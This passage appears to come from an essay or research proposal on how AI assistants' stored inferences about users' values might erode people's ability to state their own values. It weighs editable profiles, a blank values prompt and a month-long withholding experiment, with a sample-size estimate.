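ChatGPT and some other assistants already let users edit their profiles, but nobody seems to have tested whether this protects people's ability to state their values. Correcting a profile takes continuing effort, since users in Dash and colleagues' study had an average of about 32 saved notes each. Ines also has to read a note to correct it, which exposes her to the assistant's guess. If she leaves the note alone, the developer cannot tell whether she agreed with it, deferred to it or never looked at it. Asking her what matters to her, in a blank box shown before the existing notes, would avoid some of these problems.

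Holding back inferences at intervals is the only one of these designs that could reveal skill loss, because it removes the assistant's help for long enough to see what people can do alone. Rafieian and Zuo's simulated film viewers benefited from such breaks, but nobody seems to have tried them with real people's values. The assistant could keep helping Ines with letters and recipes without using what it had inferred about her values. After a month, it would ask what she wants from work and compare her answer with those of similar users whose assistants had kept using their inferences.

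Users whose assistant withheld its guesses would get less personal advice for a month, and some would resent it. People in Cheng and colleagues' study generally preferred directive answers, so a company would have a commercial reason not to withhold its assistant's guesses from everyone. But a test would need only about 175 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them.
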